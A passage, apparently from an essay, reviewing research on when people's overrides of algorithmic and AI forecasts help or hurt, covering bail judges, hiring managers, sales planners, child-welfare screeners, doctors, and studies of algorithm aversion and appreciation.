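| Score above 2 | 66% | 13 | 331 | 580 |
| Score above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 | 2,240 |

The rule that makes the most correct decisions does by far the most total harm, because it sends home 113 patients who need care. The doctors make the fewest correct decisions and do the least total harm, though their lead over the least harmful rules could come from rounding. If wrongly sending a patient home were less than about 13 times as bad as an unneeded admission, admitting everyone with a score above 1 would do less total harm than leaving the decision to the doctors.

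Alur and colleagues also tested a policy that automated 86% of the decisions and left doctors to decide only in the group where their judgment added the most. Compared with the doctors alone, it would wrongly send home about 10 more patients per 1,000 and avoid about 136 unneeded admissions. Clinical guidelines rule it out because of how much risk they accept, not because of doubts about the forecasts' accuracy. They require a formula to catch at least 99% of the patients who need care, and this one caught 97.4%.

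People can find out which kind of disagreement they have by stating their own probability before they act. A doctor who also says 10% accepts the forecast and disagrees only with the weight the recommendation gives to a needless admission compared with a missed one. The hospital should then change its threshold for every patient with that risk. If the doctor instead reports 60% to get the patient admitted, the hospital will record a forecast that nobody believed and can't learn from it.

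People can also use the harm from a mistake as an excuse to override a forecast. Someone who accepts a 1% forecast of an event but acts as if it will happen is implying that missing the event is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They should be willing to state that ratio and use it again in the next case.

### Telling the machine and asking again

A points table has no place to enter a broken leg, so a person who knew about it had to choose between the table and their own judgment. With an AI system, they can add the fact and ask for a new forecast, as with the vaccine trial.

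If the new forecast for Glotz is 1%, the person no longer needs to override it. If it is still 90% and the system's reasoning gives no good explanation, the case for an override is stronger than before, because the machine was given the fact and didn't use it. With a weaker fact, such as Glotz looking tired, the forecast might fall to 82%, and the person should usually accept that. They should also run each version of the question several times, since a small change may only be normal variation between runs.

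The person should tell the system how they know the fact. If the broken leg is a rumor with an 80% chance of being true, and Glotz certainly won't go if it is, the right forecast is 0.2 × 90%, or 18%. A system that treats the rumor as fact will forecast too low a probability.

Asking again also makes it easy to get the answer one wants. If the machine missed ten minor facts, five of which each multiply the odds by 1.5 and five of which each divide them by 1.5, the facts cancel out and a forecast of 7% should stay at 7%. But someone who enters only the five that favor their view will multiply the odds by about 7.6 and get 36%, even though every fact they entered is true. A colleague who doesn't know which answer they prefer can help by listing facts on both sides.

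People can spot a missing fact more easily if the system shows which facts matter most. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose that an algorithm pick out a few important facts about each case and leave the decision to a person, who can add what they know. In a simulation with about 1,500 homes near Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also had a lower error than showing all 43 facts. The decision-makers were simulated, so real people may benefit less.

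AI forecasting systems search the news themselves, so the public facts they are most likely to miss are recent ones. A forecast made on Monday can't include Tuesday's events, but running it again may cost only a few dollars. Alexander didn't name any fact that the treaty forecasts had missed, so he had no new information to give the systems.

Some facts aren't recorded anywhere until a person asks about them. As Alur and colleagues point out, a patient who has had little contact with doctors may be taking blood thinners that no medical record mentions. The person who asks may be no better than the machine at estimating the risk, but the machine can't make a good estimate without the answer.

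People also sometimes know facts they can't pass on to the machine. A lawyer may know about a confidential settlement, or a nurse may have only seconds to act. If the fact is as plain and decisive as a broken leg, they should override the forecast and record the reason when they can. If they have only an impression they can't describe, the best guide to whether they should override is how often their earlier impressions were right.

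## What overrides have done in courts, firms and hospitals

It is hard to count how often a judge's overrides were right because many of the outcomes are missing. A judge who jails a defendant against an algorithm's advice never finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. The "labels" are the known outcomes, which exist only for defendants whom a judge released. Employers have the same difficulty because they never see how a rejected applicant would have performed.

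### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them (15%) miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. An algorithm would also have released 800, but it would have jailed 100 whom the judge released, 25 of whom got into trouble, and released 100 whom the judge jailed. The other 95 cases of trouble came from the 700 defendants whom both would have released. If none of the 100 whom only the algorithm would have released had got into trouble, its rate would have been 95 in 800, or about 12%. If all of them had, it would have been about 24%. The judge's 15% falls between these rates, so the court can't tell from its records whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm would have.

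With real data, the range can cover almost every possible answer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 98% assuming that no jailed defendant would have got into trouble, and zero on the opposite assumption.

A simple remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. Stevenson and Doleac did this in a study of sentencing in Virginia, according to a 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Decision Making*. But a judge may have jailed a man because of a gang tattoo that appears in no database. If the tattoo did indicate a higher risk, this method leaves out private information that could justify an override, so it underestimates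 the man's risk and makes the judge look worse than the algorithm.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made a better comparison by using the differences between judges. The court assigned cases at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. A strict judge jails some people whom a lenient one would have released, and the lenient judge's cases show how such people behave after release. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about behavior after release.

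The study examines bail decisions partly because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. A judge passing sentence may also care about punishment, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may instead reflect that aim.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones.

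These results come from simulations, and their size depends on the assumptions used. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same cases with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. An algorithm did better than the judges in the cases where those errors occurred. Whether it should replace them in every case depended on how one weighs crime against jailing people.

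### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

The New York judges in Kleinberg's study had not seen the algorithm's forecasts, so the study could not test overrides. Angelova and colleagues tested them by studying judges who saw a risk score, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points table scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended jail for those who scored 6, about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail.

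To estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble. They extended a line through the 62 points to a release rate of 100% and estimated that 14.7% would have gotten into trouble if the city had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate the share who would have gotten into trouble if the algorithm had released fewer people. That share was 13.8% when the algorithm released just over 80% of defendants.

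Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not count as a bad forecaster merely for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers. On average, the judges' rate of trouble was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than someone releasing the same number of people at random. The 90% figure remained in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

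The comparison with random release is uncertain because the 69% has a standard error of 14 points. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 got into trouble. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to about 147, so the 170 jailed defendants would have added only 15, a rate of about 9%, compared with 16% for those released. The 9% has a standard error of about six points, so the jailed defendants may have been just as risky as the others. But there is little sign that they were much riskier, which is the only reason the law gave for jailing them.

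The algorithm also performed poorly, beating chance by only about one point at a release rate of about 80%. Much of the judges' deficit therefore came from their own errors rather than from the algorithm's skill.

The main doubt about the method is whether the data should be extended in a straight line. Using a curve changed the estimate for releasing everyone from 14.7% to 13.5%. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the worst-case assumption about everyone else, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Weighting each offense by its cost to society gave 91%.

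The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without questioning the defendant or hearing from the lawyers. The hearing itself took place by video and lasted under five minutes. Judges who question the defendant and hear from the lawyers before deciding might know more that the algorithm doesn't.

### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and not just by luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a rate one point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later half was, on average, 0.69 points worse.

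The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, politics, a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not clearly predict which judges were better. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this could be chance. The researchers tested eight characteristics, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one looked significant.

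The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to copy each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their copy, so they were adding something useful. The other group did worse than its copy, much as the experts in the older studies did worse than formulas fitted to their own judgments.

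The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts trouble, and paid too little attention to warnings from pretrial officers, which do predict it. They also overreacted to recent cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after they saw a defendant who had been arrested for a violent felony while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The extra jailing made no detectable difference to the rate of trouble.

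In a survey, the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

### Courts where the score was no better

The bail study does not show that every risk score beats every judge. The first randomized trial of such a score in a courtroom gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, in some cases and not in others. Judges followed its recommendation in 70% of the cases where they saw it, and their error rates were not significantly different with and without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025; also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) concluded that the score misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often.

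The trial covered 1,891 cases. If the cases were split evenly between the two groups and about 30% of defendants got into trouble, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about six percentage points. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the 2.4 points in the bail study. The trial's finding that the score was too harsh matters more here, because a judge who overrides such a score may often be right.

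In Virginia, judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. The scores may have been right, since young people do offend more often. But a judge can accept that forecast and still think young people are less to blame for their crimes. Data on new offenses can show how much additional crime resulted from the lighter sentences, but not whether the leniency was a mistake.

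Closer public attention doesn't seem to make overrides more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants changed little. The judges seem to have been trying to avoid blame rather than to predict well.

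### Hiring against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. Half of new workers left within 99 days, even though they spent their first weeks in paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they liked. Workers hired afterward stayed about 25% longer.

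The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over either. Their data covered 445 managers, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires. Managers varied widely in how often they made exceptions. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people hired had job stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

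Here too the key outcome is missing, since nobody knows how long the passed-over applicants would have stayed if they had been hired instead. But firms hired some of them in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants roughly 12% longer. Green applicants who had been passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference too uncertain to mean much.

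Some apparent exceptions may not have been overrides, because the data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have ignored the test. The pattern remained when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also used output per hour for 62,427 workers to check whether managers were accepting shorter service in return for higher productivity. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

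These results show that managers who made many exceptions would probably have done better with fewer, but not that the best number is zero. A manager's first few exceptions may be excellent and the rest poor. The managers also had little chance to learn, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs or jobs that depend on teamwork.

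### Sales forecasts

Sales forecasts avoid most of the missing-outcome problem, because a company can see what customers buy whichever forecast it used, although some demand goes unrecorded if the shelves run empty. In 2009, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where planners could adjust computer-generated figures. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

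Planners' large adjustments to sales forecasts tended to help, while small ones often did harm. This is surprising because small adjustments are easier to get right. Moving a forecast from 100 to 102 reduces the error whenever sales exceed 101, so the planner needs to know little more than the direction. Moving it from 100 to 150 helps only if sales exceed 125. If small adjustments make forecasts worse on average, planners must be getting even the direction wrong about half the time or more. They probably made large adjustments when they knew of something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones when they felt they ought to do something.

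Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve the forecast, and more often went in the wrong direction. The planners were too optimistic, even though they could see how their forecasts had turned out every month.

In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, published in 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool's stock decisions reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They measured profit because a more accurate forecast doesn't always increase it. The overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining products. A growing product has a short sales history, which is a poor guide to next year's sales, so a merchant who knows the market can add more than they could for a product with ten years of steady sales.

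### Screeners who overrode a faulty score

The best case for letting people override comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the software show the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval (recounted in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*).

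If the agency had followed the scores automatically, it would have acted on every one of those errors. The workers had their own view of each family, partly from the call itself, so they could spot a score that didn't fit. But the study shows only that people can notice when a machine is broken, not that they predict better than one that works. An agency could get much of the same protection by checking its software for faults.

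At the same hotline, the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which the agency investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' judgment reduced the gap to 9%, though this doesn't show whether they investigated the right families. In Kentucky, where a reform gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score, discretion widened the racial gap because judges overrode the recommendation in favor of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

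People also miss machine errors. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a study of liver cancer in which pathologists who saw a model's diagnosis did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The hotline workers were better protected against machine errors because some of their information came from other sources, while the pathologists were looking at the same tissue as the model.

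### Doctors, and people working with AI

Doctors' departures from written guidelines show a similar mixture. Angelova and colleagues summarize a 2021 study by Abaluck and coauthors on the treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most departures from the guideline had no basis in measurable differences in how much patients would benefit, and many doctors' choices were no better than random. But Finkelstein and coauthors found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Doctors presumably want the best for their own families, so perhaps they know when a guideline doesn't apply, though they may just be more confident.

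In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together brought gains when people were more accurate than the AI and losses when the AI was more accurate. So people who were good at the task also seemed to know when to ignore the AI, while those who most needed its advice were bad at deciding when to take it.

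*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, an earlier study, similarly found that the people who could tell when a model would help were mostly those who made accurate forecasts themselves.

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before language models were good at most of these tasks. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2025, 92 doctors said how they would manage five patients. Those who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so their input added nothing measurable to its performance. Combining human and machine forecasts has also brought little or no gain, as Byun and Wilder found with GPT-5 in 2026.

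Dividing the work between people and a machine can succeed where combining their judgments doesn't. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI system rated the cancer risk of each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Results published in 2025 showed that this arrangement found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work and a similar rate of false alarms. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

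Experts may also give a score very little weight. During the 2021–2022 admissions season at a selective American university, Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models that gave different ratings to over 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the rating from one of the models, chosen at random. A more favorable rating made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chances. The officers may have wisely ignored only the noise in the ratings, or they may have ignored the ratings altogether, in which case the university also got no benefit from the models' real information.

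### Which overrides help

People who override well seem to have relevant information that the machine lacks. The better bail judges looked at mental health and drug use, and the hotline workers had heard the call. The algorithm also omitted out-of-state addresses, but these hardly predicted anything, so judges who acted on them made their decisions worse.

Overrides also do better where the machine is known to be weak, for example when a product has a short sales history or a fault has corrupted a score.

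How often someone overrides is a less reliable guide to how good their decisions are. Hiring managers who made more exceptions did worse, but good and bad judges overrode at the same rate, possibly because they read similar reports. They would then have had similar numbers of reasons to depart from the score and differed in how well they chose among them. Among judges, seniority is no guide either.

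Large overrides may be more reliable than small ones, because people tend to need a definite reason before making a big change. But this evidence comes from sales forecasts, which can be adjusted by degrees. A judge's decision to jail someone is yes-or-no, and for such decisions the nearest equivalent to the size of an override is how far the case lies from the algorithm's cutoff. As with Glotz and the movies, a more extreme forecast takes stronger evidence to reverse.

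### Rules for rationing discretion

An organization that wants only the good overrides could restrict them in several ways. The sales studies suggest the simplest, which is to forbid small adjustments. A planner who wants to change a forecast by 3% must then find a reason for a bigger change or leave the forecast alone. Planners might exaggerate their changes to get around the rule, so the company should keep comparing the original and adjusted forecasts with actual sales.

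Requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval discourages overrides. Even a non-binding recommendation does so to some extent. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. This may be because a judge who follows a recommendation is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

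But requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't guarantee good overrides. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend an override if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend jail. Supervisors have their own reasons to be cautious, because the public hears about released defendants who commit crimes but not about harmless ones who stayed in jail.

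A stricter rule gives each person a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, conclude that a person under such a rule should override only when the gain is larger than the value of keeping that override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two cases to go. Saving the override is worth the expected gain on the last case. In one office, half of all cases offer no gain, and the rest offer 8, 10 or 12 points with equal probability. The expected gain is 5 points, so the caseworker should use the override on the first case if it offers any gain. In another office, half the cases offer no gain, 45% offer 2 points and 5% offer 82. The expected gain is again 5 points, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 on the first case and save the override for the last.

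Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often people should override depends only on the shape of the distribution of these gains. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the value of waiting would be too, so the caseworker would make the same choices. Offices where a rare override prevents a disaster should therefore save their budget, while offices where every override does a similar amount of good should spend it steadily.

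Researchers compared a model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in an emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. If a household would usually have received transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers sent it to a shelter instead fell by 19% for a typical increase in recent departures from transitional housing. Overrides were more common on Mondays, although a weekend backlog could explain that.

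This is weak evidence for a budget. The St. Louis caseworkers had no algorithm and no limit on overrides, so the study didn't test whether a limit improves decisions. The researchers reconstructed a "default" afterwards from the caseworkers' own habits, and they didn't measure whether the unusual placements turned out better.

As the hotline shows, a fixed budget would also run out when people need overrides most, because good overrides become common when the software breaks. An organization with a budget should treat a sudden increase in overrides as a reason to check the machine, and suspend the limit while it does so. A uniform budget would also restrict the 10% of judges who improve on the algorithm as much as the 90% who don't.

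Some human decisions may be worth keeping even where the machine is more accurate. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that people who provide the information a fixed rule uses can easily game it. If a human decides a small share of cases, those people have more reason to reveal what they know, and the rule can then use better information in the remaining cases. No field study has tested this with bail or lending.

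### Scoring each person's overrides

If some people override well and others badly, institutions could measure everyone and give more freedom to those who do well. The bail judges' results were consistent enough over time to make this possible in principle, but it would take many years. The average judge had about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people. With that many releases, chance alone moves a judge's rate of trouble by about 1.6 points in either direction, and the average gap between judge and algorithm was only 2.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 2,200 cases, or about 12 years.

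A short run of good results should also count for less than it seems to. Suppose the true differences between the judges' performance and the algorithm's follow a bell curve, with the average judge 2.4 points worse than the algorithm and 10% of judges better than it. A judge whose results were 1.6 points better than the algorithm's over those three and a half years would have only about a 46% chance of truly being better.

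Written reasons would give a court useful results much sooner. The 62 judges together made nearly 7,000 overrides. If they had noted the main reason for each one, the court could have pooled every override that cited an out-of-state address and learned within a year or two that it was a bad reason. More than half of the overrides put someone in jail, so the court still couldn't observe what those defendants would have done if released. It would have to estimate that from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

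## Preferring a human forecast because it is human

Some people reject a machine forecast because they would rather rely on a person, not because they claim to know a fact it left out. This is a mistake if they want accuracy and already know how accurate both sources are, but there are good reasons to want a person involved.

### The argument from equal records

Suppose an agency has scored two forecasters on the same 1,000 questions, all of the kind it now needs answered. One has a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.18, where lower is better. The director picks the first, but switches to the second after learning that the first is a program and the second is a woman with 20 years of experience.

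If the director only wants accurate forecasts, preferring the woman's because she is human is an error. Her experience and common sense are real advantages, but she had them when she answered the 1,000 questions, so her score already includes whatever they contributed. Giving her extra credit for them counts them twice. A director who prefers the program because computers are objective makes the same mistake, since the program's score already includes any benefit from objectivity.

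The argument assumes that the track records are long, recent and about the right kind of question. When they are short, knowing whether the forecaster is a human or a machine helps. Suppose that professionals usually get 75% of some type of yes-or-no question right and AI systems get 65%, and that this general knowledge deserves as much weight as 50 scored questions. If a new professional and a new system each get 16 of 20 right, the best estimates of their accuracy are (37.5 + 16)/70, or 76%, for the professional and (32.5 + 16)/70, or 69%, for the system. If each goes on to get 800 of 1,000 right, the estimates become 79.8% and 79.3%, so the professional's advantage shrinks from seven points to half a point. Where machines usually do better, the same reasoning favors the machine.

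A person may also have information that the machine lacks, or may use the same information differently. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues asked medical staff to predict which transplant patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. The staff had the same data as an algorithm. On a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect, the algorithm scored 84% and the staff scored 55%. Replacing the algorithm with the staff would have made the predictions much worse, but the algorithm's score improved by 2.42% when the researchers gave it a model of the staff's judgments.

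Another reason to value human forecasters is that many users of one machine share its mistakes. If 100 hospitals each make the wrong decision 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, about ten are wrong at once, and 30 almost never are. If they all follow the same machine on the same question, all 100 are wrong together 10% of the time. The average number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but harm may grow faster than the number of mistakes, since a patient turned away by one hospital can usually try another unless it makes the same mistake. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes, its expected value is 109 when mistakes are independent and 1,000 when they are shared. Even if independent human forecasters were wrong 12% of the time, the expected harm would be only about 155.

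A regulator could therefore reasonably prefer a variety of slightly worse forecasters, but a hospital that cares only about its own patients has no such reason. Different models can also provide that variety, and people often share mistakes because they read the same news. Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate admissions models that gave most applicants different ratings. If universities relied on different models, an applicant whom one model underrated would have a better chance elsewhere.

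### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people choose the better forecaster after seeing the forecasters' records. In the first of five experiments, 361 people and a statistical model used the same facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

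The model was off by about 22 percentile points on average and the participants by about 27. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when participants forecast airline traffic, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

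Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's record and a human's. Of these, 610 saw the model do better, yet people who saw both records were among the least likely to choose the model. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

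Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, so a participant might have expected it to be off by five points and been disappointed when it was off by 22. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. But people who had seen only their own predictions, which had larger errors, lost little confidence in themselves. Their self-confidence averaged 2.47, compared with 2.70 among people who had seen no predictions, and that difference could be due to chance.

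After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of those equally confident in both chose the human. In effect, they put the burden of proof on the model. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a preference for people that doesn't depend on beliefs about accuracy. The preference may have been mild, though, since relying on themselves cost participants in the first experiment only about 40 cents on average.

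### How much one more miss should matter

Suppose a machine has been right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a person on 65 of the same 100. Both miss the next one. The machine's record falls to 80 of 101, or 79.2%, and the person's falls to 65 of 101, or 64.4%. The machine's lead shrinks from 15 points to 14.9.

If the person's record stayed at 65 of 100, the machine would have to miss 24 questions in a row before its accuracy fell below the person's. Someone who abandons the machine after one miss is giving that miss as much weight as 24 misses.

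This calculation assumes that the machine still works as it did before, but a run of misses is evidence that it doesn't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault has made it no better than a coin toss. One miss raises that chance to about 2.5%, and three in a row raise it to about 14%, which is a good reason to check the software. A person's bad run can also be a sign of trouble, such as illness or distraction.

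### Letting people make small changes

In the 2015 experiments, people had to accept all the model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried giving people some control over the forecasts. In one experiment, 288 people predicted high school students' percentiles on a math test, knowing that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average. When they couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 points.

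In another experiment, people chose the model more often when they could change its predictions, but the size of the permitted change made no clear difference. Among those who could make no changes, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could change its predictions by up to 10 points or up to 5, and 68% of those who could change them by up to 2.

People who can adjust a model's forecast by at most two points can add at most two points to its error. Suppose people's own predictions are off by 25 points. If 47% use the unchanged model, the average error is about 21.5 points. If 68% use a model they can adjust, and every adjustment goes the full two points in the wrong direction, the average error is still about 21.3 points.

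Unlimited changes worked less well. When people could replace 10 of 20 airline forecasts with any numbers they liked, 77% chose the model, but they performed about as well as people who could change nothing.

The success of small changes seems to conflict with the evidence from sales forecasting, where small adjustments often did harm. The right policy depends on whether people are free to reject the machine's forecast. A company whose planners must start from the computer's figure may do better to forbid small changes. But if planners can ignore the figure, allowing small changes may get them to use it with little loss of accuracy.

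### Changing only the label

Researchers can test whether people prefer human advice because it is human by giving everyone identical advice and changing only its label. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice, let them revise, and measured how far they moved toward the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway toward it, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

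| Task | Weight when labeled as other people's advice | Weight when labeled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People gave the algorithm more weight every time, even on romance. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the romance result. The researchers expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but it got 11 or 12 points less.

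These participants had no track record to go on, so the label was one of their few clues to accuracy. Given seventy years of comparisons between formulas and experts, leaning toward the algorithm was a defensible guess.

People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment, participants received either one random person's estimate or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The best weight is about 0.5 for one person of similar ability and close to 1 for the combined estimate. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they preferred the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight for it. A study that reports a preference for algorithms therefore doesn't show that people trust them enough.

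Logg and colleagues' results are compatible with the 2015 experiments because the participants in their study had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen no predictions either favored the model or split about evenly. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone a track record, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. So some of what looks like a preference for human judgment is a preference for one's own judgment.

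Professionals may be less open than laypeople to advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 laypeople and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave it little weight whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an algorithm. When it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. This is weak evidence that professionals generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms, because there were only three forecasting questions and the advice would have scored about 0.34 on the modern Brier scale, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

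### What the later reviews found

Two large reviews from 2025 suggest that people have no fixed attitude toward machines. One, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people reacted more negatively to AI by a small 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

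*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Qin, Lu and colleagues, covered 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment. Where either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example where people prefer AI and skin cancer diagnosis as one where they prefer humans, even though AI has matched or beaten people at that diagnosis.

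Wanting personal treatment may be a good reason to want a doctor in the room, but it is a poor guide to whether the doctor or the machine is more likely to diagnose a cancer correctly. A patient could get the diagnosis from the machine and have a doctor explain it.

People also seem to judge machines differently when they must act on the advice. Another review, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when only evaluating it. Surveys that ask whether AI advice is good may therefore overstate how many people would follow it.

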